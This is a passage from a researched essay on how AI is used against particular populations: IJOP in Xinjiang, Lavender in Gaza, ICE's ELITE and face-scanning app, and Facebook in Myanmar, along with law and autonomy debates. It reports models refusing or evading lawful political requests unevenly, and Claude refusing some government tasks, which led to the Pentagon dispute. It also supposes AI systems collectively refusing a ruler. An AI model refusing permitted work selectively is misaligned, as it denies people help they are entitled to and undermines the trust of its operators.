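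An operator can shift these opinions with a single sentence. The researchers gave the models a system prompt that told them to champion either individual rights or government authority, and in English the models' scores under the two prompts differed by an average of 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 with no system prompt and nearly 5 when told to champion government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 rose only to 2.4. Einwiller and colleagues' authoritarian prompt had a similar effect on most of the models they tested.

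Samway and colleagues also asked four computer science students to rate 20 of the English scenarios. The students' average rating was 2.86, but individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. With so few students and so much disagreement among them, their ratings are a poor guide to what people in general think. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when answering with a number, but nine did when answering in their own words, and seven of those nine were more favourable to the restrictions. The average gap between the models and the students was small in both formats (0.22 and 0.29 points), but the models differed from one another much more when answering in their own words, from 0.60 points below the students to 0.85 above.

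### Refusals that protect governments

A refusal can also hurt the people a government is persecuting, if they are the ones asking for help. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests from ordinary citizens about lawful, peaceful politics, such as starting a petition or writing an opinion article. They kept the wording the same except for the place names and the government concerned.

The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about fictional towns. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada, but for Chinese cities it refused and suggested official channels instead. American models showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about democracies.

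The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help people organise (59.7%) than to help them express an opinion (32.6%), even when the organisers supported the government. This matches research showing that Chinese censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism but crack down on collective action. In Chinese, the models' outright refusals were less selective, and the models evaded more often. About 23% of their answers in Chinese gave only partial or heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English, so a test that counted only open refusals would miss much of the problem.

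In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by the social media company Meta, found a similar pattern in other models. The models refused 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14% for five countries that don't. Developers may simply be trying to avoid legal trouble, but a dissident in exile could still lose access to help because of a law in the country they fled.

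So a higher refusal rate isn't always better. A persecuted minority would want a model that refuses to help the police find its members but helps those members organise a protest. Telling these requests apart requires the judgement about context that models lacked in Hall's programming tasks.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military has already objected to a developer's limits on how its AI can be used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

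Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon replied that commanders couldn't depend on software that might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon had some evidence for this. According to an account of the court record in PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The two sides also disagreed over a sensitive military operation overseas.

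In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. It did this under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful. The law behind it defines such a risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems, and she found that the government hadn't adequately justified treating Anthropic as one. She also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

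On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law in that case covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a system, whatever their motives. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but in their view the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

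The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the military. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. As of late September 2026, Lin's decision still stood, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic didn't have to drop its limits, but it lost the military's business by keeping them. If a trained refusal can count as a supply chain risk, any developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

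Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the argument about them might suggest. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it wouldn't have protected a minority in another country. Neither limit would have stopped an officer from using Claude to help choose targets, as long as the officer made the final decision.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth described Anthropic's position as an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is a serious objection, because voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. Companies also can't see most of the facts behind a secret operation. If a few firms supplied the AI for a whole government, their rules could limit what the government could do. The firms might choose those rules to suit themselves, and Hall warns that companies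 could use AI to suppress their own critics too.

The argument is much weaker when the elected government is the persecutor. Elected governments have persecuted minorities with the support of the majority, and a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes doesn't protect those minorities when the persecution is legal. People don't usually think a printer must print hate leaflets just because the customer won an election, and it isn't obvious why an AI company should have to do equivalent work.

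The effect of a refusal depends largely on how much choice the government has. If several companies sell similar AI and one openly refuses, the government can buy from another. The refusal then delays the work and draws attention to it, which gives courts and journalists time to react, but the company isn't dictating policy. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would be close to a veto. But if a government could punish every company that refused, companies would soon stop refusing.

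The kind of request also matters. An arrest list based on religion has almost no legitimate use, so a developer that refuses to produce one deprives a decent government of very little. Battlefield decisions and foreign intelligence are much less clear, and an elected legislature has a better claim than a developer to set limits there. Congress could limit domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. Those limits would apply to every supplier and remain in force after a change of chief executive, though a later Congress could repeal them.

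Neither side's rules would do much to stop someone who controls the model. Hall accepts that the head of a leading AI company, or a powerful enough official, will always be able to get around a model's refusals. He has therefore started working on what he calls constitutions for AI, which are external limits on the people who run a model.

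## How AI is used against particular populations today

Most of the AI that governments now use on particular populations consists of databases, cameras and scoring programs, which are not trained to refuse requests. Officials usually collect data about a large number of people, then identify the members of a group, score individuals and act on the scores.

AI can help officials at every stage of finding the people they target. Speech and text recognition turn phone calls and scanned papers into searchable records. Face recognition identifies strangers in a crowd. A scoring program rates everyone by their similarity to known examples of the people officials want to find, and other software shows officers where the high scorers are.

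People still decide what data to collect, whose records to use as examples, how high a score has to be before anyone acts on it, and what happens then. They could use the same program to choose which homes social workers visit or which homes to bomb.

### The arithmetic of error

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 1,000 terrorists, and a program flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. That is 900 terrorists and 9,990 other people, so only about 8% of those flagged are terrorists. The program's seller could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, because it gives the right answer for almost 99% of the city, mostly by clearing people whom nobody suspected.

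| People sought | Share caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Flagged people who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3% | 30,920 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 99,000 | 91% |

The second row shows what might happen if officials lowered the score at which the program flags someone. They would catch 50 more terrorists and flag 19,980 more innocent people.

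In the third row, the government is looking for every member of a religious minority that makes up a tenth of the city. The program is no better than in the first row, but 91% of the people it flags belong to the minority, because there are many more people to find. Errors therefore hamper a government hunting a few terrorists much more than one trying to find a whole people. Better accuracy wouldn't help the minority either, since even a perfect list of its members would name people who had done nothing wrong.

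Careful human review could remove most of the wrong flags. If each review took an hour, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to check the 10,890 names in the first row. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take about 60 hours but catch few mistakes.

### The policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang

The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in China's Xinjiang region used to help choose whom to investigate. From late 2016, the Chinese government subjected Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there to mass detention, and credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* explains how the phone app that connects officials to IJOP works. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a German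 security company, reverse-engineer it.

The app prompted officials to record details such as a person's height, blood type, car and religious practice. It listed 36 "person types" for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or driving a car registered to someone else also counted as suspicious. When the central system detected something suspicious, it sent an officer to investigate and report back. Some of the people it flagged ended up in the camps.

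Most of the rules did not mention religion or ethnicity, and the system appears to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. A few rules were explicitly about religious practice, such as giving money to mosques or preaching the Quran without permission. But even a neutral rule about electricity could help persecute Uyghurs, because the officials who acted on it were carrying out a campaign against them.

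AI seems to have played a fairly small part. Some cameras could recognise faces, but much of the system appeared to consist of simple rules, such as "if the driver isn't the car's registered owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch couldn't log in to the app or examine the central computers, so it didn't know whether they used anything more advanced. Detaining people on this scale was a policy. Official documents told officers that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the app scored them on how well they did their tasks.

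China's government justifies the surveillance as a defence against terrorism, separatism and extremism. There had been real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and in 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang over five years. Human Rights Watch responds that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours on the app's list have no clear connection with terrorism. CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the system, had not answered the group's questions by publication. The face-recognition company Face++, whose code was in the app, said it had no connection with IJOP, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code didn't work.

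Language models could do work that simple rules can't, such as interpreting millions of private messages. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. Two months later, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that Chinese institutions were developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion.

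This is much weaker evidence than a copy of a police app. The ChatGPT request shows that somebody wanted such a system, but a proposal can fail to get funding. Models that understand Uyghur also have plenty of harmless uses. How far the police in Xinjiang now rely on language models is unknown. The user's choice of an American chatbot for the paperwork suggests that the work wasn't especially secret or that the available Chinese models weren't as good.

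### Lavender and the choice of targets in Gaza

In Xinjiang, Chinese police questioned people flagged by a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, cites six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said a program scored people in Gaza as possible targets for air strikes.

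The officers said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned what to look for from the records of known members. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar program without naming Lavender, and suggests clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

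In earlier wars, the Israeli army had allowed strikes on people at home only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff investigated each one at length. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's armed wing. Lavender, an AI system, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found 90% of them correct, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

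The 90% figure can't be used in the city example, because the staff measured it among people whom Lavender had already flagged. About one in ten of those people was flagged by mistake, which would be 3,700 out of 37,000. But the army lowered the required score on days when it was short of targets, and a lower score brings in more mistakes. The staff also checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is vague in a territory that Hamas governed. One source said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used an equally loose definition, fewer than 90% of those flagged were fighters.

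Some mistakes had nothing to do with the score. If a militant gave his phone to his son or brother, the system would follow the phone, and checking that the target was male wouldn't catch the mistake.

The Israeli military (IDF) denies most of this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that analysts must verify every target independently, that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike, and that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one.

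That last denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by the Israeli officer who led unit 8200's AI centre. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, in which he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. He also stressed, as the military does now, that humans make the final decision. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had a tool like Lavender, but it can't show how carefully officers checked the results during the war.

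The claims about 20-second checks depend on the unnamed officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the systems. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides mainly disagree about what a human did after the system flagged a target and before the strike.

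Much of the harm the officers describe came from policy. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which the military disputes. The officers also said that the army preferred to bomb people at home, often at night with their families there, and used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones. By this account, commanders set those civilian limits themselves, regardless of how a model might have weighed the lives involved. Other software added to the danger. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a target had entered the family home, and another miscalculated how many civilians were inside.

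The army could hardly have marked 37,000 people in a few weeks without automation. But it could have used the program to suggest names and still investigated each person, as it had before the war. One senior officer defended the statistical approach by saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving soldiers make worse decisions, but they would also make far fewer decisions if they had to investigate people one at a time.

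### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American agencies have used AI to find people for deportation, under laws that allow the government to remove people who have no right to stay. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used AI for law enforcement more than for anything else in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Some of the facts here come from the department's own published list of its AI systems.

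The data company Palantir built a system called ELITE for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a news report based on internal ICE material, describes a map of people ICE might deport, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Some addresses come from the federal health department. Fortune (2026) reported that the tool uses data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and that Palantir also has a $30 million contract for a platform called ImmigrationOS.

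The government describes a much smaller role for AI. According to DHS's own entry for ELITE, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models only extract addresses from records such as warrants. DHS says officers then review the results, which aren't a principal basis for any decision with legal effects, so it decided the system wasn't "high-impact".

Both descriptions could be accurate. Ordinary software can produce a map and a dossier, and DHS's entry covers only the AI. But an address leads officers to someone's door, so an error in it can matter a lot even if AI did nothing else. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon court that the app "could say 100 percent, and it's wrong", according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Goldman's office (2026). Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, one in ten visits to addresses with a 90% score would reach the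 wrong household. The score also measures only whether a person lives there, and the government may still be wrong about whether it can deport them.

The same officer compared ELITE to Google Maps. ICE can use the software to find neighbourhoods where many possible targets live, but agents who go there will also meet people who aren't on the map. According to Columbia Gorge News, ICE's operation in Oregon in late 2025 targeted areas instead of individuals, and officials set quotas of eight arrests a day.

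In February 2026, a federal judge found that ICE agents in Oregon had a pattern of arresting people without a warrant and without deciding, as the law requires, whether each person was likely to flee. He ordered them to stop while the lawsuit continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government appealed in April. The judge didn't need to rule on ELITE, because the duty to assess each person applies no matter how agents found them.

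A second system, Mobile Fortify, identifies people in the street. An officer photographs someone's face or fingerprints with a phone, and another agency's computers look for a match in government records. The app's databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

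Even a tiny error rate matters when a program searches so many images. If it wrongly matched two different faces once in a million comparisons, a search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 false matches. Real systems may search a smaller set and return only the closest matches, but the closest match can still be the wrong person. DHS rates the app as high-impact. ICE has used it since May 2025, but the app's entry in DHS's 2025 list, *Mobile Fortify*, describes the testing due before deployment, the impact assessment and the appeal process as all still "in progress".

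Whether DHS keeps records on protesters is disputed. The letter from members of Congress describes a video in which an ICE agent threatens to add someone to a "nice little database", though one agent's threat doesn't prove that the database exists. Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, and Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, both told Congress that there was no such database.

In its defence, Palantir says it takes care over how customers use its products. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that it has an "abiding concern" for both the work of essential government institutions and possible human rights violations. EFF objects that the company cites general legal authority but no specific legal basis for using Medicaid data in this way. Even people who support deportations have reason to ask for that legal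 basis, since patients may avoid clinics if they think ICE will get their address.

These systems differ from IJOP in important ways. They are used to find people by immigration status, courts can stop unlawful arrests, and journalists can compare what the government publishes with internal documents. But many of the people ICE detained had no criminal record, and others hadn't received a final order to leave, according to reporting that EFF cites. A future government could use the same kind of map, with different names on it, to find members of a religious minority.

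### Facebook and the Rohingya

A company can also contribute to persecution without being hostile to the victims. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, soldiers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which for many people in Myanmar was practically the whole internet.

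Facebook's ranking program scored posts, rather than scoring people as threats. Whatever the subject, it predicted which posts each user would react to, comment on or share, and put those near the top of the user's feed. Frightening rumours often do well by this measure. Suppose that for every 1,000 people who see a false rumour about a massacre, the program shows it to 1,200 more because of their shares and comments, but that for a correction it shows the post to only 900 more. If each post starts with 1,000 readers, the rumour reaches about 6,200 people in the tenth further round of sharing, and the correction reaches about 350.

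A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. That year, Facebook removed the accounts of senior military officers, including the army's commander. After an assessment it had commissioned, the company also acknowledged that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

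Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred and contributed substantially to the atrocities. Meta, formerly Facebook, replied that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and that outside advice guided its safety work in Myanmar.

The hatred on Facebook and the company's weak moderation are well documented, but the effect of the ranking program is much harder to establish. Many of the internal documents that Amnesty used concern other countries or later years, and nobody can test whether fewer people would have died in 2017 with a different program. The army planned and carried out the attacks, and it had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived. The ranking program probably made hostility more widespread, but there is no good estimate of how much.

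Facebook could have changed this by hiring more moderators who read Burmese or by giving less weight to shares during a crisis. No one at the company was blocking these changes out of a wish to harm the Rohingya. As with the Dutch childcare benefits program, the people who could have fixed the problem did not listen enough to those who were warning them.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some of the practices in these cases. Since February 2025, it has prohibited "social scoring" that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in settings unrelated to the behavior that was scored. It also prohibits building face-recognition databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may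 use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's bans leave a good deal out. The Act forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime only when the prediction relies *solely* on profiling or personality traits, so adding some objective evidence may be enough to make a system lawful. The ban on inferring race or religion has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, where a minority might most need protection. It also does not cover inferences from other kinds of data, so a program that guessed someone's religion from their shopping would be illegal only if it broke another rule, such as EU data protection law.

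The largest gap is that the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments that persecute a minority very often call it a security threat, as China's did in Xinjiang. An EU government that did the same could avoid the one law written specifically for AI, though its own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. A police force that also used the same system for ordinary crime would still have to comply with the Act.

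The Act also has limited reach outside Europe. It covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and some whose output people use there. It doesn't forbid a European company from building a banned system and exporting it to a government elsewhere, although export controls on surveillance technology might.

### Proving an intention to destroy a group

The Genocide Convention of 1948 applies in wartime and peacetime, and it has no exception for national security. It prohibits killing members of a group, imposing living conditions meant to physically destroy the group, and several other acts. But these acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". The supporters of a banned party aren't one of these groups, so the Convention wouldn't protect them.

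Courts have set a high standard for proving genocidal intent. When there is no open statement or written plan, the International Court of Justice will infer intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The Gambia has brought a genocide case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, and South Africa has brought one against Israel over Gaza. Both accused governments deny genocide. Israel says it is fighting Hamas and does not seek to destroy the Palestinians as a people.

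A program can't have this intent in law, so a court must look for it in the people who built or used the program. AI could make that intent harder to prove. If a ministry rewarded a system for cutting the cost of food aid, and the system cut off a minority's aid, officials could argue they hadn't known what it would do. Facebook's ranking program is even further from meeting the definition, since the company wanted people to spend more time on its site.

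In other cases, AI could make intent easier to prove. A leader can hint to loyal officers at what he wants and leave nothing in writing, but an engineer has to specify what a system should look for. A system prompt that called a church's members enemies, or a set of training labels for "Uyghur" and "not Uyghur", would be evidence of intent if investigators obtained it before anyone deleted it.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime against humanity of persecution covers severe deprivation of rights because of a group's identity, including its politics, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It doesn't require an intention to destroy the group, so it fits mass detention better than the Genocide Convention does. The US, China, Israel and Myanmar haven't joined the court. It can still act in some cases, such as when part of a crime takes place in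 a member state like Bangladesh, but it has no police force to arrest suspects.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

In war, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. These rules apply whether or not a computer suggested the target, but they don't specify how accurate the computer's score has to be or how long a person must spend checking it. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people must be considered civilians if there is doubt, but the protocol doesn't specify whether a one in ten chance of error is enough doubt. Neither Israel nor the US has ratified it.

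Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for over a decade without agreeing on a treaty. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under a convention on inhumane weapons and work by consensus, so one country can block a text. A group of experts at the talks has a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further consultations, but the resolution isn't binding. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

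The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people. This would rule out drones that choose their victims by face or clothing, which would be among the most dangerous weapons anyone could use against an ethnic group. The common objection that such weapons might eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers could be true when the target is a tank, but it is much less convincing for people, because a fighter who hides his weapon can look just like a civilian. Better recognition would also make the weapons more useful to someone who wanted to kill civilians.

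Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons might not have affected Lavender. According to the officers, a person approved each strike and a pilot dropped the bomb, so the system wasn't an autonomous weapon, even if the approval involved little review. A treaty meant to cover such systems would also have to regulate the human decision, perhaps by requiring that the reviewer see the evidence behind a score and have time to reject it. Inspectors would find this hard to check, because a 20-second approval and a careful one can look the same in a log unless the system also records how long the reviewer took and what they opened.

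## What changes when persecution no longer needs many people

The police in Xinjiang, the Israeli officers who approved air strikes and the agents who make arrests for ICE are all people who can refuse. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to keep records, informers to report on their neighbours, and workers to pay for it through taxes. A ruler who demands something monstrous therefore risks a mutiny, a strike or an empty treasury. The fear that AI could free rulers from this risk dates back to at least 2014, when *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raised it about soldiers.

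How much protection people would lose depends on how much they had. For persecuted minorities, the historical record is discouraging.

### How often people have refused

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, passed on an order to kill Jews in Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The battalion then shot about 1,500 people. More men dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot kept going until the end.

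Fear of punishment doesn't explain well why these men killed, since Browning found no documented case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He puts more weight on conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, blames antisemitism. On either account, the regime's need for these men did not save their victims. A commander who needs 1,000 men and expects one in five to refuse can send 1,250.

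The men's distress did lead their superiors to change methods. Officers later gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited in Soviet territory and used the battalion more for clearing ghettos and loading trains. Many of the trains went to Treblinka, where a few dozen German staff and roughly a hundred guards killed some 900,000 people. Even without AI, the killing there needed few people, but finding and transporting the victims took many more.

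Refusal works better when it comes from a whole unit that a ruler can't replace in time. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and some tank crews joined him. Officers of Alpha, a KGB unit, later said they had refused to storm the building. They had reason to exaggerate their defiance after Yeltsin won, but no assault took place, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in anyway.

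*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because large peaceful crowds make soldiers more likely to change sides. But the gap may also exist because people choose peaceful methods where a regime is already weak. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that internal protest hasn't brought down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

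A large part of the population also usually supported these campaigns. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that its security forces come from. A small minority with few soldiers has never had much of this protection, so a majority has more of it to lose.

A few disloyal officials can help a persecuted minority. In 1943, a German diplomat in Copenhagen leaked the date of a planned round-up of Denmark's Jews, and Danes ferried about 7,000 of them to Sweden. If an AI system loyal to the government had planned that round-up, there might have been nobody to leak the date.

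### Which helpers AI could replace

AI could replace some helpers much sooner than others. Reading and record-keeping are already within its reach, but much physical work isn't.

| Helpers | How they can hold a ruler back | What AI could take over | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Mutiny, or stand aside during a revolt | Flying drones, watching borders, choosing targets | Repairs, fuel and ammunition; searching homes and guarding prisoners |
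| Officials | Delay, leak or resign | Reading files, deciding cases, drafting orders | Checking facts that aren't in any record |
| Informers | Lie or stay silent | Reading messages and listening to calls | Planting devices; reporting talk that no device picks up |
| Workers | Strike, emigrate or hide income | Office work first, physical work later | Mines, farms, power lines and chip factories |

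Informers may be the easiest to replace. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers for a population of 16 million. If each resident spoke and wrote 15,000 words a day, a small language model could read everything for about $24,000 a day, or $9 million a year, at an assumed price of ten cents per million words. Collecting the words would cost far more. The system would also flag many innocent people, but a government that didn't care about those mistakes could watch the whole population with a small fraction of the Stasi's staff.

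Physical force is harder to automate. A drone can kill someone in a field, but arresting a family and keeping them in a camp requires physical labor, vehicles and buildings. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 if factories made enough of them. That would be cheaper than nearly any guard, but today's robots can't do most of a guard's work. Killing may therefore become possible with few people before mass detention does.

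Even an automated army would need mechanics, fuel, spare parts and replacement chips, and many of these would come from abroad. The remaining workers would each have more power to disrupt the regime, as air traffic controllers can disrupt a country's flights. But a ruler who needed only 2,000 technicians could pay each of them $1 million a year, for a total of $2 billion a year. He could also choose them for loyalty and have AI watch them constantly, which would be much harder with 200,000 soldiers.

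Forethought expects that once robots can make and repair other robots, a ruler could replace even his closest allies. Strikes would then achieve little. The AI systems might still refuse orders, and because copies of a model tend to behave alike, all the systems in a force could refuse at once, unless the ruler controlled their training.

### States that don't need their citizens' work

Citizens could also lose influence without a coup or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Elections are the most visible form of this dependence, but states also need taxes, soldiers and educated workers, and they rely on most people to obey the law without constant force. This dependence gave states reasons to build schools and extend political rights, including in autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which later became democracies.

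If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. The government would then lose less revenue by neglecting its people's health and education or taking away their rights. AI police would make protest less threatening to the government. Competition would push governments in this direction even if nobody wanted the result, because a country that kept humans in its army and offices might fall behind one that didn't. People might still vote while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain them. Kulveit and colleagues think that this process could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

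Concerns about AI replacing human labour extend to humanity as a whole, but the change would affect some groups earlier than others. Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay. In a standard economic model with that share, expelling a tenth of the workers lowers output by about 6%. If labour's share fell to 5%, the same expulsion would lower it by only about 0.5%. The state might gain, because it would have fewer people to support. A group that lived on government payments could then lose everything through a change in the eligibility rules, without anyone in power losing anything.

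The main evidence for the economic argument comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. But they exaggerate when they claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to provide free health care and many public jobs while restricting political rights, so they are better evidence that citizens can lose political influence than that they will fall into abject poverty.

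Researchers also dispute whether oil causes dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. If the comparison with AI holds, a lot depends on who collects the income from AI and how strong democracy is when that income starts to arrive.

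Being useful to a state has also been poor protection for people it hates or exploits. American slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive and working but not to free them. In November 1943, Battalion 101 helped to kill tens of thousands of Jewish forced labourers in occupied Poland, although the German war economy needed workers. Conversely, many states look after pensioners and severely disabled people who will never pay much tax, because voters want this and some of them expect to need the same help. Dependence on labour is one of several restraints on governments, and AI wouldn't automatically remove the others.

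### How a regime could become permanent

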